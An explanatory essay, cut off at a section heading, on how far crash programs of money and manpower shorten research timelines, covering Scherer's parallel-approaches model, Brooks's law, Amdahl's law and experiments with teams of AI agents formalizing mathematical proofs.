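# Crash programs: how far money and manpower shorten the time to a technical goal

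## What a crash program is and what it would mean to buy time

A crash program is a sudden, large and temporary increase in money and people that a government or company aims at one technical goal to reach it sooner. The term dates from the second half of the 1940s, according to Dictionary.com. The Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, ended around that time. Later examples include the Apollo Moon landings and Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program of 2020. People who want faster progress on energy, Alzheimer's disease or removing carbon from the air have called for crash programs in those fields.

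Such calls assume that more money and people can shorten the time it takes to solve a problem. The man-month, a common unit for planning software projects, rests on the most optimistic version of this assumption. The software engineer Frederick Brooks (1974) pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* that the unit implies ten men can finish in one month a job that takes one man ten months. Brooks allowed that this may be true of picking cotton, but it is false of pregnancy, which takes nine months and can't be divided among several women. Research falls somewhere between the two, and its sponsors usually have to commit their money before they know how much time it will save.

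### What sets a crash program apart

Funding for a crash program typically rises and then falls steeply. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, found this pattern in all three of its cases. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues suggest in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations* that the surge rarely lasts because agencies and companies tolerate suspended routines and overridden authority only while they believe they face an emergency.

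A single stated goal matters as much as the money. Federal energy research received about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, in 2008 dollars, the same as Apollo's yearly average. But energy research had several, sometimes conflicting goals, including a wider range of fuels, commercial success and a cleaner environment. It has no clear date of success, so we can't tell whether the money made it succeed sooner.

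Some efforts use the language of crash programs but do not move at the same pace. D'Souza and colleagues exclude the Biden administration's Cancer Moonshot, which had a budget of $1.8 billion over seven years, from their list of missions for this reason. They also separate crash programs from big construction projects with deadlines, such as the Panama Canal, which used existing technology. The atomic bomb required technology that had not been developed yet. In such cases, planners cannot work out at the start how much labor the goal will take, so adding people is a much less predictable way to save time.

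### Effort, time and the elasticity that links them

Calendar time is the number of years from the start of an effort to its success. The effort rate is the money spent or the number of people working each year. Total effort is the effort rate added up over the whole project, and can be measured in researcher-years. A hundred researchers supply 2,000 researcher-years in 20 years, and two hundred supply the same amount in 10.

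A crash program raises the rate of effort, and whether it also raises the total effort depends on how much time the higher rate saves. A program can have a larger total but a lower rate than another. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States spent $118 billion on energy technology research between 1974 and 2008, more than the $98 billion it spent on Apollo. But the energy spending averaged about $3 billion a year over those 35 years, less than half of Apollo's rate.

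The elasticity of time, written *e*, puts a number on that saving. It is the percentage by which calendar time falls when the effort rate rises by 1 percent. If a project would take T₀ years at an effort rate of R₀, then at a rate of R it takes

T = T₀ × (R / R₀)^(−e)

Take a project that would last 20 years at its present effort rate:

| Elasticity (*e*) | Calendar time at twice the effort rate | Calendar time at ten times the effort rate | Total effort at twice the effort rate |
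|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 2 years | unchanged |
| 0.5 | about 14 years | about 6 years | 41 percent more |
| 0 | 20 years | 20 years | 100 percent more |

The last column follows from the formula because total effort is the effort rate multiplied by the time, which makes it proportional to R^(1−e). Reaching the same result faster takes no extra researcher-years if the elasticity is 1, but it takes more if the elasticity is lower.

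People have also argued for values outside the table's range. In the early 1960s General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, insisted that the quickest way to develop a weapon was also the cheapest, which amounts to an elasticity above 1. The economist F. M. Scherer recalls the exchange in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011) and traces Schriever's position to overhead, the fixed costs that a slow project keeps paying every year. That seems right for projects that drag, but much less obviously so for those that already move fast. "Brooks's law", which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, implies an elasticity below zero.

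The elasticity can also change within one project. A serial step is a step that cannot begin until another has ended, or that takes a fixed time however many people work on it. Suppose 5 of the 20 years consist of serial steps and the other 15 of work that divides perfectly among more people. Doubling the effort rate then cuts the project to 12.5 years, an elasticity of about 0.68. Applying that figure to a tenfold increase would give a forecast of about 4 years, which is less than the serial steps alone take. The project would actually take 6.5 years, and no budget could bring it below 5. So an elasticity measured on a modest expansion can badly overstate the effect of a huge one, and crash programs are huge expansions almost by definition.

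### Being fast and being faster than otherwise

A crash program saves the time between the date it succeeds and the counterfactual date, when researchers would have reached the goal without the program. Nobody observes the counterfactual date. A program that started in 2000 and succeeded in 2006 would save fourteen years if ordinary research would have reached the goal in 2020, but only one year if ordinary research would have reached it in 2007. The program's budget, headcount and timetable would be the same in both cases.

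Writers on the subject often don't estimate when a project would have finished without a crash program, and use the usual duration of similar projects instead. D'Souza and colleagues do this when they credit Operation Warp Speed with cutting a typical ten-year timeline to ten months. The ten-year figure comes from other vaccines, most of which nobody was in a comparable hurry to finish, so it is weak evidence of when this one would have arrived with ordinary funding. They also assert that market forces and standard government practice would not have produced the atomic bomb before Germany could build one. They may well be right, but they don't estimate when the bomb would have arrived instead.

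The usual comparison may make crash programs look more effective than they are. D'Souza and colleagues sensibly advise governments to reserve them for technologies that are past basic research but not yet close to market. To the extent that governments already do this, they launch crash programs where success is within reach, and some of the speed that follows comes from having started near the goal.

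Emergencies also make it harder to tell how much time the money saved, because in a war or a pandemic regulators hurry, procurement officers skip steps and rival agencies cooperate. If a wartime program finishes three years earlier than it otherwise would have, the extra researchers may account for only one of those years. A sponsor who copied the budget in peacetime would then save much less time.

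By the same logic, a program that looks slow may still have saved time. One that takes thirty years saves twenty if the goal would otherwise have taken fifty. Missing a deadline shows only that the deadline was too early, not that the program failed to save time.

Running the same project twice, once with the surge and once without, would settle the matter. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, noted that research projects can seldom be repeated under controlled conditions, so he worked mostly from assumptions about how research proceeds. Historical cases are also few. D'Souza and colleagues list only seven American "innovation missions" that cost more than $1 billion, and concede that the list would change with the definition of a mission. One of the seven, the Space Shuttle, ran for 39 years, so it is hard to call temporary.

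Historians have only indirect evidence of when the goal would have been reached without the surge. They can look at forecasts that experts made before it, at rival teams that worked without one, and at how much of the science was in place when the money arrived. The guesses these produce can differ by years.

### Three views of when a surge saves time

Economists who studied weapons development, including Scherer, hold that effort buys time because a sponsor who does not know which design will work can pay for several at once instead of waiting for each to fail before trying the next. RAND's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* recommends this, along with faster spending on each project, when time is important. Scherer adds that the cost rises ever more steeply as the expected time shrinks.

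In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks argues that adding people cannot speed up some work, because the steps that must be done in sequence determine how many months it takes. He says a manager can draw up a workable schedule with fewer people and more months, but never one with more people and fewer months.

D'Souza and colleagues argue that whether a crash program can succeed depends on the state of knowledge, since such programs can apply new science but "rarely generate it". Craig Thompson, then head of the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer center in New York, makes the same argument about cancer research in the center's *Mission Possible*. He says NASA had the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, whereas cancer researchers still lack some of the basic science.

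These positions overlap more than they first appear to. Scherer accepts that putting more talent on a task brings diminishing returns, and Brooks accepts that some tasks divide well. D'Souza and colleagues praise the vaccine program for backing several technologies at once, but doubt that the same method suits cancer, where each discovery may have to build on the one before. All three sources leave open how much of the work toward a particular goal consists of independent attempts, how much consists of steps that depend on earlier ones, and whether a sponsor can tell beforehand.

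These views lead to different expectations. If more effort saves time wherever there are untried approaches, large surges should usually reach the goal earlier than it would otherwise have been reached, with each further year saved costing more. If serial steps dominate, each addition to the surge should save less time, until further additions save none. If existing knowledge determines the pace, two programs with equal budgets should get very different results depending on how much of the science each one starts with. On this last view, it makes little sense to look for one elasticity that fits all research, because even a single field's elasticity could be near zero for decades and high soon after a basic discovery.

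### Why forecasters of AGI care

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, face the same question when they use the history of AI to predict its future. By the usual dating, AI research began at Dartmouth College in 1956, but most of the effort in the 70 years since then came late. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts about 102,000 AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, and finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by about 11 percent a year. If it had grown at that rate from the beginning, the last ten years would contain about 65 percent of all the researcher-years so far, and ten more years of such growth would add nearly twice as many as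 the first 70. If the elasticity is 0, AGI needs some fixed number of years, and the coming decade counts the same as each of the previous seven. If it is 1, AGI needs some fixed number of researcher-years, and the coming decade holds more chances of success than the whole history of the field. With data to the end of 2020, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when counting years, 8 percent when counting researcher-years and 15 percent when counting computing power, though for the last figure he also gave some weight to a later starting date.

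## The view that effort buys time by trying many approaches at once

A sponsor who pays for several approaches at once doesn't have to wait for each to fail before trying the next, and in a long search that wait can take up most of the project. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 filament materials for his light bulb, and researchers tested several thousand microorganisms before discovering the antibiotic aureomycin. Scherer had searches like these in mind when he built his 1966 model of how the time a project takes relates to its cost.

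### Ten approaches, in turn or all at once

Scherer starts with a project that has N possible approaches. Each has the same chance p of success, costs the same amount M and takes one period, which could be a month or five years. The failure of one approach doesn't change the odds of the others, and the project needs only one success.

Each approach fails with probability 1 − p, so all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

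P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Scherer's example has ten approaches, each with a 20 percent chance of success. All ten fail about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10), so the project succeeds about 89 percent of the time, whatever order the sponsor tries them in.

If the sponsor runs all ten approaches at once, the project takes one period and costs 10M. If the sponsor runs them one at a time and stops at the first success, the project needs the second approach only 80 percent of the time, the third only 64 percent of the time, and so on. Adding the ten terms (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ...) gives an average of about 4.5 periods and about 4.5M. Spending at ten times the rate thus cuts the expected time about 4.5-fold, an elasticity of about 0.65.

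The sponsor can also run the approaches in batches. On the same assumptions, the averages are:

| Approaches at a time | Expected time | Expected cost | Extra cost per period saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 periods | 4.5M | |
| 2 | 2.5 periods | 5.0M | 0.25M |
| 5 | 1.3 periods | 6.6M | 1.5M |
| 10 | 1 period | 10M | 10M |

Trying two approaches at a time instead of one saves two periods and adds only half the cost of one approach. Going from five at a time to ten saves only a third of a period and adds the cost of more than three approaches.

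Trying approaches in parallel gives even better returns when the search is long and each candidate is unlikely to work. Suppose each approach has only a 1 percent chance and the sponsor never runs out of new ones to try. Success takes 100 periods on average if the sponsor tries one approach per period and about 10.5 if it tries ten, an elasticity of 0.98. Ten such approaches rarely produce two successes in the same period, so the sponsor pays for very little unnecessary work. This is the strongest case for the view that effort buys time, and in it researcher-years are nearly interchangeable.

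### What each further saving costs

Scherer proved that the steepening cost in the table holds generally under his assumptions. He also compared running every approach in one period with spreading them evenly over 25 periods. Running them all in one period costs about 4.3 times as much for a 99 percent chance of success, 3.0 times as much for 95 percent, 2.5 for 90 percent, 2.0 for 80 percent and 1.4 for 50 percent.

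Haste adds more to the cost when the sponsor insists on near-certainty, because the sponsor must then plan far more approaches than it will probably need. A slow program can cancel most of them after an early success, while a one-period program must fund them all. With a 50 percent target, there are fewer approaches to fund, and half the time none succeeds, so the slow program also tries them all. Wartime sponsors tend to want both speed and near-certainty, which is the most expensive combination in the model.

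Sometimes a second approach saves money as well as time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) returns to an example published in 1961 by Richard Nelson, who also wrote RAND's study of parallel projects. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of showing that its design is good. A good design needs another 20 months and $50 million. Otherwise, the design needs another 50 months and $100 million. With one prototype, the fighter takes 58 months and $90 million on average. With two at once, it takes 50.8 months and $88 million, because the higher chance of finding a good design saves more than the second prototype costs.

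Scherer replies that Nelson left out the cheaper option of building a second prototype only if the first is unsatisfactory, and a third only if the second is too. This takes 65.7 months and costs $80.4 million. The Air Force therefore does pay for speed, but only about $500,000 for each month saved. The price is low because prototypes cost little compared with the full development program, which is one of the conditions under which RAND recommended parallel projects.

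How many approaches to run at once also depends on what success is worth. Scherer argued in 1966 that a sponsor should hurry more when the result would bring larger yearly benefits. He disputed the claim, common in military circles at the time, that running everything at once is always best. In his 2011 calculations, each trial has a 1 percent chance of success, costs $1,000 and takes a year, and success brings benefits of $25,000 a year. The most profitable one-year program runs 108 trials and succeeds 66 percent of the time. A program that holds some trials back for a second year takes 1.42 years on average, but it can run up to 174 trials and succeeds 83 percent of the time. It is substantially more profitable, even after counting the cost of the delay. Adding a third or fourth year makes little difference.

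*The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) reports that RAND economists concluded that approaches beyond the first three or four add little. That seems right for fighter designs, where each has a decent chance of working, but it would be bad advice for someone screening microorganisms.

### Starting a stage before the last one has finished

Parallel approaches shorten the search for a design that works. The sponsor still has to produce that design, and concurrency, which means starting a later stage before an earlier one has finished, can shorten the time this takes. If testing takes four years and building a factory takes three, doing them in sequence takes seven. Starting the factory halfway through testing reduces the total to five.

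To save those two years, the sponsor risks wasting the money it spends on the factory. If the factory costs $1 billion and the design has a 70 percent chance of passing its tests, the expected waste is $300 million. The risk grows when a sponsor combines concurrency with parallel approaches, because it may pay for several factories and need only one. The Manhattan Project took this risk when it built plants for both uranium and plutonium.

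Weapons programs that began production before testing ended have both succeeded and failed. In *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, Glass (1988) cites the Pershing I missile as a success. The Pentagon approved production more than two years before field tests began, and the missile met its most important goals without significant delays or extra costs. The Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun also went into production well before testing ended. The tests then raised doubts about its effectiveness, especially at long range, and the program ended in 1985 after the Army had bought 146 guns.

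A failed test can delay a program and add to its cost, since the manufacturer may have to stop production, redesign the product and rebuild what it has already made. *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding* (Oakley, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes recent cases. The US Navy committed over $3.4 billion to six Constellation class frigates before it had finished the basic and functional design. More than three years into construction, the functional design was only 87 percent complete. In November 2025 the Navy announced that it was ending work on four of the six. The Coast Guard also began building a polar icebreaker without a complete design, which contributed to a nine-year delay.

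Programs that wait for complete designs also run late. Glass compared 14 major weapons from the 1970s, measuring concurrency by how much of the initial operational testing remained when the Pentagon approved production. The most concurrent programs averaged 288 percent of their original unit cost, and the least concurrent averaged 193 percent. However, concurrency accounted for only about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth, and it was almost unrelated to delay (a correlation of 0.12).

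Glass measured delay against each program's own plan. If the concurrent programs had shorter plans and overran them by no more than the others, they probably delivered sooner. This is mild support for concurrency, though the sample is small. The Pentagon never drew up sequential plans for the same weapons, so nobody can say how many years concurrency saved.

### Where the assumptions break

In Scherer's model, an approach can take several periods but never less than one, so no amount of money can finish a project in under one period. Extra spending can at most remove the wait between attempts.

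Alzheimer's research illustrates how much time parallel attempts could save and the limit on that saving. MIT News' *How a new approach to funding Alzheimer’s research could pay off* reports on a proposal by the finance professor Andrew Lo and three co-authors. They assume that a drug takes 13 years to develop. At the success rates of the time, the next approval could take 260 years, the equivalent of 20 attempts in a row. Lo's team listed 64 approaches that a fund could pursue at once for $38.4 billion. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one would succeed, and the wait would fall from 260 years to 13. Even ten times as much money would not shorten it further, because each drug would still take 13 years to develop.

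MIT News gives odds of 99.59 percent that at least two of 150 trials would succeed, which is what you get from 150 independent trials with a 5 percent chance each. But most Alzheimer's research had concentrated on one explanation of the disease, the build-up of amyloid plaques in the brain. If that explanation is wrong and many of the drugs rely on it, they will tend to fail together, and the true odds would be lower.

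Shared assumptions can similarly reduce the benefit of trying Scherer's ten approaches at once. Suppose all ten depend on one scientific idea that has a 50 percent chance of being right, and each has a 40 percent chance of working if the idea is right and no chance if it is wrong. Each approach still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 89 percent to just under 50 percent. Adding another hundred approaches based on the same idea would not raise it above 50 percent.

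Scherer thought this was a particular danger when a single organization runs all the approaches, because its teams tend to stay close to the ideas its professional leaders favor. His example is the Air Force's early emphasis on heat sinks, which absorb the heat a missile warhead encounters when it re-enters the atmosphere. A sponsor who wants many independent chances should therefore probably pay rival organizations instead of enlarging one.

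A surge also saves less time when the sponsor has a good idea of which approach is best. Scherer points out that a sponsor trying approaches one at a time will start with the most promising and can often stop there. If one approach has a 60 percent chance of success and the other nine have about 14 percent each, the overall chance is still 89 percent. Trying them in turn then takes 3.2 periods on average instead of 4.5, so running all ten at once saves 2.2 periods instead of 3.5.

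Learning from failure has a similar effect. When all the approaches run at once, no team can learn from another's failure. Suppose the sponsor instead runs ten approaches in turn, and each failure raises the next one's chance of success by five percentage points, from 20 percent for the first to 65 percent for the tenth. The project then takes 3.4 periods on average and succeeds 99.7 percent of the time. Running all ten at once is still faster, but it costs nearly three times as much and fails 11 percent of the time. Scherer accepts that learning reduces the cost and length of slower schedules, but correctly argues that haste still costs extra. Even so, a sponsor who expects to learn a lot from each failure has much less reason to hurry.

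Some conditions that the model leaves out favor running approaches at the same time. A sponsor that wants the best solution, rather than any that works, can choose among several successes. Teams may also exchange ideas or share equipment that none could afford alone. Managers of the Manhattan Project treated their uranium processes as rivals until 1944 and then, as Lenfle describes, fed the output of one into another. Scherer allowed that such benefits could make it cheaper to speed up a very slow project. He doubted that they would generally outweigh the cost of haste, partly because teams probably learn more from others' finished work than from work still under way.

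His 1966 paper contains much less about a shortage of good researchers. He keeps p and M the same whether the sponsor hires one team or a hundred, although he accepts elsewhere that talent has diminishing returns. If expanding tenfold means hiring weaker teams, each with a 10 percent chance of success instead of 20, the chance that at least one of ten teams succeeds falls from 89 percent to 65. Raising it to 89 percent again would take about 21 of the weaker teams, at more than twice the cost.

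## The view that some work cannot be hurried by adding people

Scherer's teams don't have to talk to each other, because each one pursues its own approach. Once a sponsor has chosen an approach, extra people must divide the same job, learn what the others have already done and make their pieces fit together. Brooks learned how much time this takes when he managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's new line of computers. It was late and cost several times the estimate. By his account, more than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 man-years between 1963 and 1966.

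Brooks objected to adding people to a project that had already fallen behind. He did not conclude that IBM should have used a small team, since he calculated that 200 people would have needed 25 years to do the work if men and months were interchangeable.

### Why extra people can slow a project down

Adding people can slow a project because of the training and communication they require. Newcomers have to learn how the system works, and teaching them takes time from the people who were doing the work. Steps that must be done in sequence, such as testing how the finished parts of a system work together, would by themselves make extra people useless but not harmful.

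A team of n people also contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which means 3 pairs among three people, 10 among five and 1,225 among fifty. If keeping in touch with each colleague takes 2 percent of a person's week, ten people would lose 18 percent of their time and do the work of about eight. Twenty-five people would lose 48 percent and do the work of 13. Forty people would lose 78 percent and do the work of fewer than nine, so growing from twenty-five people to forty would cut the team's output by about a third. Managers can avoid most of this loss by routing communication through a leader, which takes only n − 1 links, but the team's output then depends heavily on how well the leader has divided the work.

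### Adding two people to a late project

In Brooks's example, three programmers have a job planned to take four months. After two months they have finished only the first quarter of the work. If the rest of the plan was right, and a month has four weeks, 36 person-weeks remain, which the three can do in 12 weeks. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends four weeks training them.

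During those four weeks only two people make progress, and they complete 8 person-weeks of work. The remaining 28 person-weeks take five people 5.6 weeks, so the project takes 9.6 weeks instead of 12. Training takes 4 person-weeks of an experienced programmer's time, but the newcomers later contribute 11.2, so on these figures the manager was right to add them.

Brooks was gloomier because a job divided among three people must now be divided again among five. Some finished work goes to waste, and testing takes longer. If this adds 12 person-weeks of work, the newcomers save no time at all. The result also depends heavily on how much work is left when they arrive:

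| Time the original three still need | Time with two more people | Time with two more people and 12 person-weeks of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 16.8 weeks | 19.2 weeks |
| 12 weeks | 9.6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 6 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 4 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 7.2 weeks |

Brooks's law therefore holds for this project only near the end. With the extra work, it applies to the last twelve weeks instead of the last six.

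### Evidence from software projects

Brooks admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated the law, though in 1995 he still thought it the best rough approximation to the truth. Abdel-Hamid (1989), in *The dynamics of software project staffing*, tested it with a computer model of how a software team hires, trains and works. He simulated the staffing of an actual project to examine how far men and months were interchangeable on it. In a 1991 book based on this research, he and Stuart Madnick concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but doesn't always make it later. Newcomers slow the team down at first, so adding them early is much safer. These results depend on the model's assumptions about training and communication, but a simulation can run the same project twice with different staffing.

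In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, the software engineer Steve McConnell (1999) went further and argued that the law isn't even a good approximation. He accepted that every project reaches a point after which new staff do more harm than good, but thought this point comes later than Brooks implied. Most managers track progress so badly that they believe they are 90 percent finished for the last half of the project. A team that thinks it has three weeks to go may have six months, plenty of time for newcomers to become useful. He also called a month of training absurd for a project only two months old.

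McConnell's best point is that a project that adds staff and then misses its deadline would probably have missed it anyway. He cites a survey in which business software projects overran their original schedules by 120 percent on average. Programmers may blame the newcomers for a delay caused by an unrealistic estimate, which could explain why the law feels true to people who have lived through such projects. But McConnell has no data comparing late projects that added staff with similar ones that didn't, and a manager who doesn't know how much work is left can't tell which row of the table applies.

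In a database kept by QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, projects with large teams took about as long as the average project. Large teams helped somewhat on small systems, but the benefit disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Large teams also produced more defects, and their projects cost about three times the average for a 50,000-line system and almost eight times the average for a million-line system. If most of the extra cost was for people, the elasticity of time with respect to team size was close to zero.

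These figures probably make large teams look worse than they are. QSM compared projects that had large teams with average ones. It did not compare late projects that added people with late projects that didn't. If companies put large teams on projects that were already in trouble, as QSM suspects some managers had little choice but to do, the extra people might have helped those projects finish in average time instead of later.

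### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much faster a job can go if part of it must stay serial. He was writing about processors, but the arithmetic applies equally to people. If a share *s* of the work is serial and the rest divides perfectly among n workers, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

When a fifth of the work is serial, five workers finish 2.8 times as fast as one, ten finish 3.6 times as fast and a hundred finish 4.8 times as fast. Adding workers shrinks the time for the rest of the work toward zero but leaves the serial time unchanged, so no number of workers can finish more than five times as fast as one. Doubling the team from one to two cuts the total time by 40 percent, but doubling it from ten to twenty cuts it by 14 percent, and from a hundred to two hundred by only 2 percent.

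These are upper limits, since the formula leaves out training and communication. A sponsor can sometimes raise the limits through concurrency, which leaves less of the work serial. The formula also assumes a job of fixed size. As *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes, John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people can instead use extra processors to do a bigger job in the same time. That helps a sponsor who wants more results, but it doesn't bring a particular result sooner.

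### Teams of AI agents

Some of Brooks's reasons apply only weakly to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can read a project's files in minutes, so it needs little training from its colleagues. With no training period and no extra work, the two newcomers in Brooks's example would cut the remaining time from 12 weeks to 7.2. Agents still have to coordinate and wait for serial steps.

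Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, timed teams of one to five agents on coding jobs with twenty subtasks each. In the most divisible version, eighteen of the subtasks were independent, and in the least divisible, sixteen depended on one another. Amdahl's law limits five agents to about 3.6 times the speed of one agent on the first version and 1.2 times on the second. Adding agents sped up the divisible jobs most and the serial ones almost not at all. Only the teams running Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit on the divisible jobs.

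Teams of agents that received their assignments in advance had a median speedup of 1.36, while teams that chose their own tasks had a median of 0.88, slower than one agent working alone. Members of the self-organized teams overwrote each other's files, started tasks before the earlier ones were ready and spent whole rounds exchanging messages without finishing anything. This looks a lot like Brooks's law, although there were no newcomers to train. On serial jobs, where agents had to wait for one another, teams with fixed assignments used 5.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent and worked only 1.13 times as fast.

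Teams can also get worse results than a single worker. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team in 260 set-ups, giving both the same computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects of a company at once, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35 to 63 percent. On step-by-step planning in the video game Minecraft, a single agent succeeded 57 percent of the time, while all four kinds of team had success rates between 17 and 35 percent. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

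Comparing teams with single agents on a fixed budget tests whether dividing the work is efficient, but a crash program raises the budget. Its sponsor still has to choose between agents that cooperate and agents that each try the whole problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies and found that teams scored about 4 percentage points lower, on average, than single agents that got repeated attempts or a comparable budget. In one of these studies, a single attempt was right 67 percent of the time, and the majority answer of five agents was right 75 percent. After the same five agents debated their answers, accuracy fell to 72 percent. On such questions, Scherer's parallel attempts explain the whole benefit of having five agents.

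*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which teams of 10 to 80 AI agents had 12 hours to build an online fantasy game. All the games were bad, and as the teams grew, the share of code changes that made it into the shared program fell, steeply for two older models. Eighty agents running Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes and left most of them unresolved. Newer models coordinated better, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

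Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference to the games, although fixed assignments had helped a great deal in Mieczkowski's experiments. This is probably because Mieczkowski and colleagues had already cut the job into twenty subtasks, each with its own test, while nobody had done this for the game. A leader saves time by dividing the work, and can only do so if someone knows how.

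Searching for security flaws needs much less coordination, because an agent that misses one doesn't hold up the others. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and fifteen open-source projects to search, and they found flaws at a roughly constant rate until they had 266. Even in this kind of work, copies of one model are less independent than the same number of people. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents working at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. If agents choose research approaches the same way, a thousand of them may make far fewer than a thousand independent attempts.

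### Proofs that divide among a thousand agents

Teams of AI agents have had some of their largest successes so far in formalizing mathematical proofs, which means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. This work is unusually easy to divide. Once someone has stated an intermediate result precisely, one agent can prove it while another uses it to prove something else. Lean checks each proof, so nobody has to read a colleague's work before relying on it. The main danger is that an agent relies on a stated result that turns out to be false.

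In August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the final proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Even this project nearly failed for the reasons Brooks gave. In the early attempts, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements depend on which and shows every agent what still needs a proof.

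Anthropic then repeated the job with 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, and finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the larger team wrote only a third as many tokens, so its effort rate, in tokens per hour, was only about three times as high. Even with an elasticity of 1, tripling the effort rate would have cut the time from 11 days to just under four. The rest of the gain must have come from the job needing less work. The agents ran a newer model, wrote a proof one-seventh as long, and started with a list of 60 statements and 47 lemmas (minor results) that the first team had already proved. The experiment shows that 1,000 agents can work on one proof without getting in each other's way, but not how much time the last 900 saved.

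Mathematicians had expected to need years. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a project to formalize the same theorem in Lean, and The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he has a five-year grant for it. Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days. Much of that difference comes from faster workers rather than more of them, so it is weak evidence of how much a hundred extra mathematicians would have sped up Buzzard's project. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the agents also had help from his project, following its plan for the opening of the proof and adapting 106 files from it and another human-led project. Most of what they wrote isn't yet fit for Mathlib, the shared library on which mathematicians build further proofs.

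The agents' own schedules were also far too long. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished it that evening.

The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, was a much bigger job. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to formalize it in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, explains that the team had to find a different argument to get around the most serious one, in the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

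Another project aimed at the same classification gives some idea of how much the parallel work itself contributed. A team led from Tsinghua University had spent about six months on four of the theorems the classification depends on. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that one of these theorems required 30,298 linked statements. The longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before had 458. The system ran independent tasks side by side but made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time. This was 4.2 times as fast as doing everything in sequence. By Amdahl's law, at most 24 percent of the work can have been serial. If the serial share was that high, adding agents could never have produced a fivefold speedup.

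All these teams started from proofs that mathematicians had already found. When a reviewer discovered a gap in Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Wiles spent a year trying to fill it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded would work. During that year, he could not have handed a thousand helpers a list of statements to prove, because he didn't yet know which statements would lead to a proof.

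## The view that the state of knowledge decides

Wiles was missing an idea, and no sponsor can schedule when an idea will come. D'Souza and colleagues argue similarly that because basic science "does not conform to deadlines", a crash program can shorten engineering once researchers know the principle, but does little for a goal that still depends on discoveries.

Their evidence includes two wartime efforts against disease. During the Second World War, an American commission developed the country's first licensed flu vaccine in less than two years. Scientists already knew from work begun in the 1930s how to isolate, grow and purify the virus, so the commission could concentrate on manufacturing and testing. Crash programs in the 1940s failed against anthrax and other exotic germs, which scientists understood less well.

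The Manhattan Project also spent most of its money on engineering. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein writes that the plants that made uranium and plutonium accounted for about 80 percent of the cost, and the Los Alamos laboratory for 4 percent. This fits the view only loosely, because the cheapest part of a project may still delay the rest.

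### Five conditions for a crash program

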